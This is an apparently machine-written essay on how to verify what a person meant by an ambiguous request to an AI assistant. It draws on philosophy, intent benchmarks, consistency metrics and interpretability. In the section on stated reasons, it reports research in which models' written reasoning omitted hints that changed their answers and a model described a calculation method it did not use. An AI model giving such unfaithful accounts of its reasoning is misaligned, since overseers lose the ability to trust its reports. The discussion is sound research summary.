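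### Four views of what there is to verify

What it would take to verify that the manager meant "move" depends on what sort of fact, if any, makes it true.

On the most sceptical view, there is no fact about what the manager meant beyond what she says and does and what she would say and do. Quine held this about translation. Kripke's sceptic reaches a similar conclusion about meaning in general, although Kripke calls the idea that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable" and tries to preserve ordinary talk of meaning without such facts. Wright (1984) holds that a whole community does no better than a lone speaker at securing objective meaning, though a "thinner" notion of correct use can survive. On the sceptical view, a verified reading is one that fits all the manager's actual and possible behaviour, and a rival reading might fit just as well.

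The best reply is that these arguments apply equally between humans. If they show that an assistant can't know what the manager meant, they show the same about her deputy and her husband. Kripke's sceptic extends the argument from past meaning to present meaning, so it applies even to the manager herself. Yet people arrange calls with each other every day and mostly turn up at the right time. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their result also covers human observers, and that since people often agree about what others want, they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. The sceptical arguments are therefore no reason to trust a language model's reading less than a colleague's. They leave open whether a model shares the assumptions of the people it works for, which can vary between models.

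The arguments also don't excuse a misreading. An assistant that cancelled the call can't defend itself by saying there was no fact about what she meant, because she would still object to the result. Reiland's *Rule-Following II* surveys recent answers to Kripke's paradox. Philosophers have not agreed on one, but people can still check a calendar for evidence of what she meant.

Common sense suggests instead that there is a fact about what the speaker meant and that she has privileged access to it. When the manager is asked on Monday whether she wanted the call cancelled, she says no at once, without looking through her emails for evidence. Wright describes people as "effortlessly, non-inferentially and generally reliably authoritative" about states of this kind. On this view, a reading is verified when the speaker understands the question and sincerely confirms the reading. Lahiri's claim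 that only the user can judge whether a specification matches her intent fits this view best.

It is hard to explain where the manager's authority about what she meant comes from. Kripke argued that no inner experience could pick out addition rather than quaddition, and Wright himself finds the authority puzzling, because what someone means also has to fit what she would say and do in situations she has never considered. People also sometimes misreport their own choices. A defender can answer that authority doesn't require infallibility. We believe the manager unless we have a reason not to, such as a lie or a lapse of memory. That is enough to answer whether she wanted the client call cancelled, but it gives weaker support to what she says about an unusual case she had never considered.

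The philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, in different ways, let the best overall interpretation settle what a person meant. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Davidson's view, the meanings of a person's words and the contents of her thoughts explain each other, so an interpreter has to work out both together. Davidson thought this was possible only if the interpreter assumes that the speaker is largely rational and right about most things. Dennett held that having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in ways that others can reliably predict by attributing them. In the manager's case, the interpreter would consider her 2.10 train, her habit of keeping appointments with clients and her annoyance on Monday. The reading "move" explains all three, while "cancel" explains two of them only with extra assumptions. On this view, a reading is verified if it is part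 of the interpretation that makes the most sense of everything she says and does.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result is the strongest objection to this view. A manager who reliably defeats her own aims is just as predictable as one who achieves them, so we can't tell which she is by predicting her behavior. We have to assume she is rational, and that assumption doesn't come from the evidence. Davidson could accept this and reply that without the assumption nobody could interpret anyone. But people don't entirely agree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which participants disagreed about the rational answer to a puzzle about choosing between gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. So two careful interpreters might disagree about whether the manager "really" wants fewer meetings, though they are much less likely to disagree about whether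 she wanted this client call to take place.

Finally, her intent may partly take shape when someone asks about it. Armstrong and Mindermann mention research in which changing the order of questions changed people's assessments of their own values. The late lunch is a likely example. When the assistant asks the manager whether it counts as "afternoon", her answer can settle what to do next, but it can't show that an earlier guess was wrong. If so, to verify a reading one would have to check that she gives the same answer when the questions are reworded or reordered. Even a stable answer might be one she formed only when someone first asked.

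This seems right about the lunch but wrong about the client call, because she had a train to catch and already wanted to be out of the office by two before anyone asked her anything. The research shows that people's answers depend on the questions, but it doesn't show that they had no intentions beforehand. An assistant that treated every intent as unformed could excuse any misreading by claiming that the person hadn't yet decided what they wanted.

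For most requests, all four views support using the same evidence, but they differ when the evidence conflicts. Suppose the manager says on Monday that she did want the call cancelled, but an email from Thursday shows her promising the client a new date. If she has privileged access to what she meant, we should believe her unless she has forgotten or is covering for the assistant. On the best-interpretation view, the email counts for more, because "move" explains why she wrote it. If people can form an intent while being asked about it, she may have settled on "cancel" only on Monday. The sceptic would say that there is nothing to find out beyond the email and her statement. In practice, someone should show her the email and ask again.

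### Whose word to compare it with

A *reference* is whatever someone compares an inferred intent with. Five kinds are commonly available, and they differ mainly in whether they contain information the model did not already have.

| Reference | What it adds | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The person's earlier statement, such as "never cancel on a client" | Her own words, from before the result could influence them | It may not cover the case, or she may have changed her mind |
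| Her later confirmation | Her own view of this particular request | She may misremember, decide on the spot or agree to something vague |
| Her later behaviour, such as rebooking the call herself | Evidence that doesn't depend on how anyone words a question | Circumstances may have changed, or she may be making the best of a mistake |
| An expert's label | A reading from someone other than the model | The expert may have only the same text to go on |
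| Another model's verdict | A cheap second reading of thousands of requests | It may share the first model's habits |

It is easy to read too much into her behaviour. If she never rebooks the client call, she may have wanted it cancelled, or the client may have gone elsewhere over the weekend. Her behaviour is most informative when it makes sense on only one reading. For example, she would have no reason to spend twenty minutes on Monday finding a new time if she had wanted the call cancelled.

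Labels by experts and models are much easier to collect than statements from the people concerned, so researchers often use them instead. In *Intent Speaks Louder*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used such labels to build a model that imitates users, which developers can use to test assistants without recruiting people. They had the model Qwen3.5-9B sort every user message in a large collection of real chatbot conversations into one of six conversational moves: starting a task, amending it, supplying information, repairing an error by the assistant, setting the assistant's role or tone, and accepting or continuing.

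To check the labels, three experts independently labelled 1,315 of the messages without seeing the model's answers. When the model read the user's message, it agreed with the experts 87.88 per cent of the time (kappa 0.82). When it had to predict the user's next move from only a profile of the user and the conversation up to that point, it agreed 71.39 per cent of the time (kappa 0.60). So the profile and earlier conversation revealed a good deal about what users would do next, and reading the message itself raised agreement by about 16 percentage points.

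Neither figure measures agreement with the users, because the experts, like Potts and Sudhof's tagging models, could only infer what the users had meant. Suppose, for illustration, that the experts were right about the users 80 per cent of the time. The model agreed with them on 87.88 per cent of messages, so it must have matched a correct expert label on at least 67.88 per cent of messages and a wrong one on at least 7.88 per cent. Its accuracy about the users could then be anywhere from about 68 to 92 per cent. To narrow that range, the researchers would have to know whether the model and the experts tend to make the same mistakes. They may well do so, since both have to rely on what people usually mean. If the manager says "clear" to mean "keep clear", for example, an expert and a model may agree on the wrong reading, "cancel".

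The six labels would miss most misreadings anyway, because they leave out the content of the request. "Clear my Friday afternoon" starts a new task whether she wants the meetings moved, cancelled or left alone. Wang and colleagues designed the labels this way, which suits their purpose but limits what others can conclude from the figures. The model also mistook 9 per cent of the messages that the experts labelled as repairs for amendments. This means it sometimes treated a complaint that the assistant had got something wrong as an ordinary change to the task, and a developer looking for misreadings would want to catch those complaints.

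Expert labels are still worth having because an expert who reads the whole conversation, including what the user wrote after the answer, has evidence that the model lacked when it replied. Several experts can also correct each other's slips, though they can't supply information that the text leaves out.

### Eliminating readings, and the one nobody listed

The most direct way to use the manager as a reference is to list the possible readings and ask questions that rule some of them out. Suppose the assistant sees three open choices in her request. It could move or cancel the one-to-one, move or cancel the client call, and decline or accept new invitations. That makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 readings, and suppose they are all equally likely. It asks:

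- Should the one-to-one take place on another day?
- Should the client call take place on another day?
- Should I decline new invitations?

Each answer halves the list, from eight readings to four, then two, then one. In general, picking out one of *n* equally likely readings takes log₂ *n* yes-or-no answers, rounded up, if each question splits the remaining list as evenly as possible and she makes no mistakes. But if she answers each question correctly 95 per cent of the time, and her errors are independent, all three answers are right only 86 per cent of the time (0.95³).

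Suppose she wants something that isn't on the list. She would like the assistant to move the one-to-one and decline new invitations, but she wants a colleague to take the client call at 2.30 on Friday, as planned. She truthfully answers yes, no and yes. That leaves the assistant with one reading, in which she wants the client call cancelled, so it cancels the call.

Her answers ruled out seven of the eight listed readings but not the ninth, unlisted one, so the ninth is now more likely than it was. Suppose there was a 5 per cent chance at the start that she meant the ninth, that a colleague should take the call, and an 11.9 per cent chance of each listed reading. Only the ninth and one listed reading fit her answers, so the chance that she meant the ninth has risen to 5 ÷ 16.9, or about 30 per cent, yet the assistant has finished its questions and treats the remaining listed reading as certain.

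The assistant needs to ask a question that lets her say something it hasn't thought of, such as "What should happen to the client call?", because she would give the same true answers if it repeated the same three questions. A "something else" button helps less, since she has to notice that the options don't cover what she wants. An assistant can make a missed reading less likely, but no question guarantees that every reading has come up, because the assistant can't count the readings it hasn't thought of.

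The assistant can therefore verify its reading only against particular alternatives. If the manager says on Thursday, before any email goes out, that the client call should take place on another day, the assistant has excellent evidence that she wants it moved and not cancelled. This relies on ordinary assumptions, such as that she understood the question and doesn't habitually ask for the opposite of what she wants, but her colleagues make those assumptions too. Her answer doesn't show that she would accept 8 am on Monday, so the assistant has to ask about that separately.

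## Testing whether a model tracks intent or only its usual wording

The manager can be asked what she meant. A developer can't ask everyone who will use an assistant, but still needs to know whether it follows what people want or only reacts to the words they usually choose. Both behaviors give the same result on most requests, so a test has to include requests where the results would differ.

### What understanding could mean

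People who agree about a model's test results may still disagree about whether it understands, because they mean different things by "understand". *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes *ability-based* accounts, in which a machine understands if it behaves as it should and does well on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). On these accounts, the evidence of understanding is a track record, such as the share of requests on which an assistant did what people wanted.

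A good average score is weak evidence about an unusual case, such as a manager who uses "clear" to mean "keep clear", and it can be hard to tell which past cases would be better evidence. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, imagine a doctor who consults a model about a puzzling patient. She needs to know how well the model does on similar patients, but she can't tell which patients are similar without knowing the disease.

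Other accounts require a link between words and the world. Bender and Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between words and what speakers intend by them. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable and learns which replies tend to follow which messages, although it has never seen the things they describe. Then it cuts the cable and answers in place of one islander. Its small talk is convincing, but when the other islander writes that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, it can't help because it doesn't know what bears and sticks are.

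On this view, good answers never show understanding without evidence of what *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes as appropriate connections to perception, action or bodily engagement with the world. The argument applies less directly to current assistants, which often learn from images and people's ratings as well as text. A language model's training text also includes far more about bears than the octopus could learn from two islanders, so the model might well give useful advice. The octopus is still a good warning about tests, because its long run of convincing small talk didn't show how it would handle an emergency.

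In a third group of accounts, understanding depends on having the right mechanism inside the model. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), a system understands a subject to a high degree if it has an internal model that compactly captures how things in that subject depend on each other and supports successful predictions in a wide range of conditions. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, distinguish three levels of understanding. At the first, a model has a concept that unites the different ways one thing appears. At the second, it connects such concepts into facts and keeps track of changes. At the third, it replaces memorised facts with a compact rule that connects them. The evidence comes from examining and altering the model's internal activity.

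The manager only needs the model to perform reliably on the requests she will actually make. The other accounts matter to her because a link to the world or a sound mechanism would be a reason to expect this. Without such a reason, a developer has to generalise from a limited number of test questions.

### Why a short exam works for people

Teachers often use a few questions to judge whether a student understands a concept. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works for people and why it may fail for models. People misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, and each way produces a pattern of errors. For example, someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get the definition wrong and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. A few well-chosen questions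 can therefore rule out every misunderstanding people are likely to have.

Mancoridis and colleagues state this formally. Let *X* be the set of all texts relevant to a concept, including possible definitions and examples. An interpretation *f* gives each text in *X* the value 1 if it counts as valid and 0 if it doesn't, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. Let *F*ₕ be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A *keystone* is a minimal set of texts *S* for which this holds:

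- if *f* belongs to *F*ₕ and *f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*

The guarantee covers only interpretations in *F*ₕ. If a model can interpret a concept in a way no person would, it may answer every question in *S* correctly and still misunderstand the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the villages that were supposedly only façades.

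Suppose a manager asks a human assistant to clear her Friday, and the assistant moves a client call, explaining that one shouldn't cancel on clients. The manager can reasonably expect the assistant to do the same on other days and when she words the request differently. She has less reason to expect this from a model, which might give the same explanation and then cancel the call when she writes "free up" instead of "clear".

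To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. When a model defined a concept correctly, they tested whether it could also use the concept. The models defined concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time, but were much worse at using them.

| Task after a correct definition | Reported failure rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
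|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Write an example that meets given conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first reported rate is twice the share of wrong answers, so that a model that guesses has a rate of 1. Guessing would get half of those questions wrong.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to rhyme when completing a poem, and then recognised that its words did not rhyme. When Mancoridis and colleagues also required several correct classifications before crediting a model with the concept, its performance on further questions improved only modestly.

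They then tested whether the models had a consistent but wrong idea of each concept or several conflicting ones. They asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then showed it its own answer in a separate query and asked whether it was an example. Someone who wrongly believes that haikus have a 5-8-5 syllable pattern would pass this test, because she would recognise her own faulty haikus as haikus. Incoherence was scored from 0, when a model's answers were always consistent, to 1, when they were no more consistent than chance. The average was 0.22, with scores ranging from 0.03 for o3-mini to 0.64 for GPT-4o.

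Mancoridis and colleagues' second procedure doesn't need experts to mark the answers. They gave a model questions from MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice exam questions. For each conceptual question it got right, the model wrote five related questions, answered them, and then graded its own answers. It also wrote and graded slightly wrong answers, so that a model couldn't score well by approving everything. In about 31 per cent of cases, the grade didn't match whether the answer was meant to be correct (a rate of 0.62 after doubling). They call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because each mismatch means that the model made a mistake in either the answer or the grade, while mistaken answers that it approves aren't counted.

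### Criticisms and newer models

The LessWrong forum post *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* objects that people also memorise definitions they can't apply. Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how often people who define a concept correctly then misuse it. They give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept supposedly would not make, but without a human comparison, nobody can say how much of the gap between defining a concept and applying it is peculiar to models. Their formal definition is also very strict. One misclassified poem makes *f* differ from *f*\*, and people who know what a haiku is sometimes miscount syllables.

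The post also argues that doubling makes the errors look larger, so it halves all the rates. That is right for classification but seems wrong for writing and editing. Mancoridis and colleagues say they doubled the errors on tasks where guessing is right half the time, and guessing would not produce a valid haiku half the time. The models therefore seem to have failed about 40 per cent of the writing and editing tasks, not the 20 per cent given in the post. Even with its lower figures, the post says that the results are some evidence that models generalise badly, and that people probably would not fail as often.

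Nobody appears to have rerun the benchmark on models released in 2026. The closest follow-up, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), gave new tests of self-agreement to ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In each test, a model produced something with a stated property and then judged whether it had that property. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 when asked for a valid example and 0.67 when asked for an invalid one. GPT-5 scored higher on both, at 0.96 and 0.91. The averages correspond to incoherence scores of 0.11 and 0.33, which have a mean of 0.22, the same as in 2025. The match is probably a coincidence, because the models and concepts were different.

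Another benchmark, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), found a similar gap in logic proofs. Models made invalid steps while writing proofs, but when the researchers later showed them those steps, every model flagged all of its own errors and rated them as elementary on average. So a model may be able to recognize an invalid step and still make it during a longer task.

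A developer should therefore test the same reading in more than one way, for example by asking the assistant to explain what "clear my Friday afternoon" means in a given context, carry out the request, and judge a finished calendar. If the assistant explains that a call should be rescheduled and then cancels it, its explanation did not predict its behaviour. If all three results agree, the assistant is consistent but may still have misread the request.

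### Varying the intent and the wording separately

A model that follows intent should give much the same answer when someone rephrases a request and a different answer when they want something different. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) measure this by varying the intent and the wording of each intent, giving the model every version many times, and splitting the variance of its answers into three parts.

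Let *I* be an intent, *p* a wording of it and *v* the model's numerical answer. E stands for an average and Var for a variance. The three parts are:

- **Intent:** Var_*I*(E[*v* | *I*]), or how much the average answer changes between intents
- **Wording:** E_*I*[Var_*p*|*I*(E[*v* | *p*])], or how much the average answer changes between wordings of the same intent
- **Residual:** E_*I*[E_*p*|*I*(Var(*v* | *p*))], or how much the answers vary when the wording stays exactly the same

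Dividing each part by the total variance gives three shares, IS, AS and MU, which add up to 1. Kunievsky and Evans then calculate how much of the variation caused by the request is due to its intent, which they call the meaningful variability share (MVS), and combine it with IS in an Intent Comprehension Index (ICI):

- MVS = IS ÷ (IS + AS)
- ICI = 2 × MVS × IS ÷ (MVS + IS)

The index is high only if the answers change a lot with intent and little with wording.

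Suppose the manager wants to know how many minutes it takes to get to a client's office. She words the question two ways for a taxi and two ways for a bus. The assistant answers each of the four versions many times, and its answers to each version have a variance of 4. These figures are invented.

| Request | Mean answer in minutes |
|---|---|
| "How many minutes is it to the client by taxi?" | 10 |
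| "How long will a cab to the client take me?" | 12 |
| "How many minutes is it to the client by bus?" | 20 |
| "How long will the bus to the client take me?" | 22 |

The mean is 11 minutes for the taxi and 21 for the bus, and the overall mean is 16. Each intent's mean is 5 away from the overall mean, so the intent part is 5² = 25. Each wording's mean is 1 away from the mean for its intent, so the wording part is 1² = 1. The residual is 4, for a total of 30. The shares are 83 per cent for intent, 3 per cent for wording and 13 per cent for the residual (they don't add up to 100 because of rounding). MVS is 25 ÷ 26, or 0.96, and the index is 0.89.

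Kunievsky and Evans had GPT-4.1 write questions that call for a rough numerical estimate in five subject areas, including health and personal finance. They describe 24 tasks, each with 12 intents and 10 wordings, and asked each of five models for 25 answers to every version. The total of about 1.77 million answers implies 24 tasks per area, because 24 overall would give only 360,000. To get new wordings, they translated each question through a series of languages and back into English. GPT-4.1 filtered out versions that didn't keep the original meaning, and human checkers confirmed that the rest had largely preserved it.

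In the two smaller LLaMA models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), intent accounted for about 20 per cent of the variance. Most of the rest was residual, so these models often gave quite different answers to the same words. In the three larger models (LLaMA 70B, Gemma 12B and Gemma 27B), intent accounted for around 50 per cent. Size was only part of the explanation, because the 70B model's index was only modestly higher than the 12B model's. In all the models, questions about social planning were more sensitive to wording than questions about health, transport or personal finance.

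The larger models also reacted more to wording, and the two smallest had the highest MVS. Those high scores don't mean the small models understood people better, because answers that hardly depend on the request will hardly depend on its wording either. Kunievsky and Evans therefore recommend the combined index.

The index also depends on the intents the tester chooses. If the taxi and bus rides took 11 and 13 minutes on average, and the other two parts stayed the same, the intent part would fall from 25 to 1 and the index from 0.89 to 0.25, even though the assistant would be no worse at telling a taxi from a bus. Scores are therefore useful for comparing models on the same tasks, but a score of 50 per cent does not correspond to a fixed level of understanding. The five models are also small and old compared with the leading systems of late 2026, so the figures are weak evidence about those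 systems.

A more serious limit for misreadings is that the test assigns exactly one intent to each wording. Kunievsky and Evans usually create a new intent by changing a detail in the text, such as the income in a question about tax, so a model can respond to the new intent by noticing the new detail. But when a request is underspecified, the same words can express different intents. If one manager says "clear my Friday afternoon" to mean "move my meetings" and another says it to mean "cancel my meetings", the test can't represent the difference. To include such cases, a developer has to leave the request unchanged and put the distinguishing evidence elsewhere, for example in each manager's earlier emails.

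### A consistent misreading can score as well

Suppose the manager asked about the taxi to work out when to leave her desk. She wants the time from her desk to the client's meeting room, which is the ride plus 15 minutes for leaving her building and signing in at reception. The assistant always gives the time for the ride alone, so its answers average 11 and 21 minutes when she wanted 26 and 36. Its index is still 0.89, even though it misreads every request.

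This happens because none of the formulas contains the answer she wanted. When error is measured against that answer, the average squared error is the average squared gap between the assistant's mean answer for each intent and the answer she wanted, plus the wording part, plus the residual. Here it is 15² + 1 + 4 = 230, of which 225 comes from the misreading. The index includes the 1 and the 4 but leaves out the 225.

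The same can happen with actions. For choices that aren't numbers, Kunievsky and Evans replace variance with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the outcomes are. Suppose that however a manager words her requests, her assistant always cancels the meetings when she asks it to clear an afternoon and always books a room when she asks for one. Its index would be a perfect 1, even if she always wanted the meetings moved instead of cancelled.

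Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge that they measure consistency, not correctness. They give the example of a model trained only on economic data from 2020. It answers a question about 2023 with the same outdated figures however the user phrases the question. They argue that the model understood the user but has old facts. That is fair for outdated facts, but it doesn't apply to the taxi answers, where the assistant was wrong about what the manager wanted to know.

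Medical evidence also suggests that consistency is a poor substitute for correctness. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared each model's self-consistency with how often it repeated mistakes that doctors had confirmed in realistic clinical cases. The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after adjusting for medical exam scores. The association was significant (p = 0.036), but it rests on only ten models, and within individual models, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes on that concept. The association also weakened substantially when they left out a test in which a model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. The association may arise because some models readily approve incomplete work, which would make them look consistent and also let mistakes through.

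The main weakness of the variance test is that it measures whether a model's reading is stable but not whether it is right. A developer can fix this by asking people to write down what they want before they see any answers, then comparing the model's readings with what they wrote.

### Wording that sounds like a request

A model that relies on wording may also detect requests where there are none. *Omni Demand Understanding* (Chen, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14 models that process speech, 12 of which also process video. In some scenes, a person wanted something from the assistant. In others, the speech only sounded like a request, such as when it came from a television or the speaker was talking to someone else. If the manager says "Clear my Friday afternoon" to her deputy while the assistant is listening, the assistant should do nothing.

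In audio-only scenes without a request, 11 of the 14 models wrongly detected a request more than half the time. Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest error rate, at 16.0 per cent. Error rates for questions, commands and complaints averaged 11.5 percentage points above each model's overall rate. The hardest scenes were those in which the words came from the wrong source or addressed someone else.

The models also recovered less of the key information than they did on average when people expressed a need indirectly, without wording it as a request. The gap was 7.2 points in scenes with video and 8.2 points in audio-only scenes. Both errors fit Chen and colleagues' suggestion that models rely too heavily on request-like wording. In the video scenes, Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 82.9 per cent of the key points in the spoken request but only 44.7 per cent of those that required sights, sounds or earlier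 conversation.

A model that interprets requests well may still find requests where there are none, an error that a test made up only of real requests would miss. Seed 2.0 Lite had the highest score for recovering key information from audio-only scenes, at 78.0 per cent, but it found a request in 80.7 per cent of the audio-only scenes that had none.

These rates don't show how often assistants make such mistakes in everyday use. Most of the scenes were synthetic, and Chen and colleagues removed scripts in which the words alone made it obvious there was no request. The models also had to fill in a form about the user's request, which may have encouraged them to find one. The error is probably less common in text chats, where people usually address the assistant directly. But an assistant that reads the manager's email will see many requests meant for other people.

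### What a model's stated reasons add

Suppose the assistant explains, "I cancelled the client call because you have a train at 2.10." The explanation is *faithful* if the train influenced the decision. It can mention a real train and make good sense without being faithful.

Researchers at Anthropic tested written reasoning for faithfulness in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the reasoning written before that answer mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. These results show that written reasoning can leave out something that changed the answer, though both models date from early 2025 and the rates may be different now.

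An explanation can also describe a process that didn't take place. Queloz and Beckmann discuss research by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) on how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimates that the answer is near 92, another works out that it ends in 5, and together they give 95. When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the last digits and carrying the 1, which is correct but which it hadn't used.

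Queloz and Beckmann think this kind of mismatch follows from how language models work. In people, the ability to explain something usually goes with the ability to do it, so we take a good explanation as a sign of competence. A language model's output comes from many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality, and those that produce an explanation may differ from those that produce an action. This account fits the gaps Chacón Sartori found between explaining and acting.

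A developer can test the explanation about the train by removing the train from the calendar, keeping everything else the same, and running the request several times with and without it. If the assistant cancels the call much less often without the train, the train influenced the decision. If it cancels just as often, the explanation is doubtful but could still be true, because the assistant may have had two reasons, each sufficient on its own. Similarly, researchers have found that when they suppress one part of GPT-2, a small early language model, other parts can take over its function.

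A stated reading is easier to check than a stated reason. If the assistant says, "I took 'clear' to mean 'cancel'", anyone can compare that with the calendar. The statement may correctly describe the result, which is what the manager needs in order to object, even if it poorly explains how the model chose the reading. The reason matters more to a developer, who wants to predict what the assistant will do on other Fridays.

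### What its internal states add

Kwon's probe detected information about intent that some models didn't use in their replies. Queloz and Beckmann credit a model with understanding only if it has a sound internal mechanism, it uses that mechanism reliably and in the right cases, and the mechanism controls the output.

Lindsey and colleagues described to Claude 3.5 Haiku a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, severe pain in the upper right abdomen and mildly raised liver enzymes. They asked which other symptom to check for, and the model suggested visual disturbances. Doctors ask about these when they suspect preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but the researchers had not mentioned the disease. The model might have reached the diagnosis internally, or it might just have learned that the words for these symptoms tend to occur together. To find out which explanation is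 right, researchers have to change something inside the model.

Lindsey and colleagues traced which of the model's internal features activated which others. A *feature* is a pattern of activity that represents something, such as a disease. The description activated features for preeclampsia, which in turn activated features for its other symptoms. Features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the bile system, were active too. When they suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's leading suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a sign of the rival diagnosis. So the preeclampsia features had helped to produce the original answer.

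Researchers could try the same with the manager's request by looking for features that distinguish "move" from "cancel", suppressing those for "cancel", and checking whether the assistant moved the call instead. If it did, they would have good evidence of which reading had led it to cancel, even if it had explained its action differently. This evidence would be stronger than that from Kwon's probe because it would connect the inferred intent to what the assistant did.

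It would still be evidence about only one request. Queloz and Beckmann say the diagnosis result supports trust only for that type of diagnosis in that type of case. The traced network is also an approximation that leaves some of the model's activity unexplained, and there may be no single mechanism. In one study they cite, researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could perform a task without the rest of the network, and found several sets with little overlap. A developer who finds one sound mechanism behind the reading "move" can't assume the assistant will use it next time.

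An internal reading might show when to ask the manager what she meant, though it can't show what she meant any more than a stated reading can. In the diagnosis example, the rival explanation was active inside the model even though the answer didn't mention it. Similarly, if features for both "move" and "cancel" were active before the assistant changed the calendar, a developer could have it stop and ask which she wanted. This would work only if competing readings were regularly active when the assistant misread a request. It would fail for an assistant that had learned to read "clear" only as "cancel", because there would be no competing reading to detect.

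## Finding out what the person meant: records and clarifying questions

Even a complete account of a model's internal activity would leave out whatever the manager never told it. That information has to come from her, and she can supply some of it before the assistant does anything. A workable procedure has four steps:

1. Before seeing any answer, the person writes down the purpose of her request, its limits and one result she would not accept.
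2. The assistant lists the readings that the request and the record still allow.
3. It asks her to choose between readings only where they lead to different actions.
4. When her intent changes, she or the assistant updates the record before the work continues.

For "Clear my Friday afternoon", the manager might write:

- Purpose: leave the office by two to catch the 2.10 train
- Limits: no meetings before 9 am
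- Unacceptable: the client call never takes place

These lines settle most of what her request left open. The purpose rules out keeping both meetings where they are, the limit rules out 8 am on Monday, and the last line rules out cancelling the client call. She might still want to take the call herself next week or have a colleague take it on Friday. The client would get a different email in each case, so the assistant should ask which she wants. It has no reason to ask whether she is travelling for work or pleasure, because the calendar would look the same either way. It also shouldn't ask whether to move the one-to-one to Monday or Tuesday if she doesn't mind which.

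She should write the record first because seeing a result can change what she says she wanted. If she sees a pleasantly empty week before anyone asks what she wanted, she may sincerely say that cancelling was fine. An earlier record helps her, or a developer testing the assistant, tell a change of mind from a misreading. Including the unacceptable result helps the assistant recognize which mistake would be serious. The three-part form is a practical suggestion and has not been tested.

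Suppose the client writes on Thursday that he can only talk on Friday, and she decides to take the call from the train. She should replace the line about the call in the working record with "client call stays at 2.30, by phone", so that the assistant doesn't have to work out which line applies. She should also keep a dated copy of the old line. If the assistant had already moved the call on Wednesday, it acted correctly on the record it had then.

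### What people leave out of a request

No record of what a person meant will be complete. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* that a description of every detail in a picture might have to be about as large as the picture's pixel data. People sensibly leave most things out, but they are poor judges of which omissions are safe. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) describe someone who asks a bank's chatbot to pay her rent. She expects it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month, but it pays immediately from her current account and triggers overdraft fees.

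Psychologists have repeatedly found that people overestimate how well others understand them. Elizabeth Newton demonstrated this in 1990 for her doctorate at Stanford. As The Pastor's Workshop's *Tappers and Listeners* describes it, she gave some participants a list of 25 well-known songs. Each chose one and tapped its rhythm on a table while a listener tried to name it. Listeners identified three of 120 songs, or 2.5 per cent. The tappers had predicted 50 per cent, according to another summary, also called *Tappers and Listeners*. Listeners heard only knocks, without the tune that the tappers heard in their heads. Taps carry far less information than words, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about ordinary requests.

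Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, asked speakers to say ambiguous sentences aloud, such as "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle", and try to convey one of the two meanings. Most overestimated how often their listeners understood. Overhearers who knew the intended meaning did not systematically do so, which means that knowing the meaning was not enough to cause the overconfidence. Keysar attributed it to an illusion of control, as when people expect better luck from lottery numbers they picked themselves.

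The University of Chicago Chronicle reports that, even after a warning, speakers thought their intonation had conveyed what they meant. They overestimated how well they had been understood more often when the structure of the sentence was ambiguous than when a single word was. The effect may therefore be weaker for a word like "clear", although the manager would first have to notice that the word is ambiguous.

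People type many of their requests to assistants, which makes email a closer comparison. In *Egocentrism over e-mail*, Kruger, Epley and colleagues (2005) ran five experiments and found that people tend to overestimate how well they communicate by email. In one, recipients judged whether a message was sarcastic or sincere. According to the student newspaper Chicago Maroon, they were right about 75 per cent of the time when they heard the message and 50 per cent, no better than guessing, when they read it. They didn't realise how often they were wrong. In another experiment, described in The Psychologist, people emailed a joke. Those who had first watched someone perform it were more likely to overestimate how funny the recipient would find it.

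Kruger and colleagues think people struggle to set aside their own perspective, which is a different explanation from Keysar's. On either account, rereading the request before sending it is a weak safeguard, because the manager will read "clear" the way she meant it.

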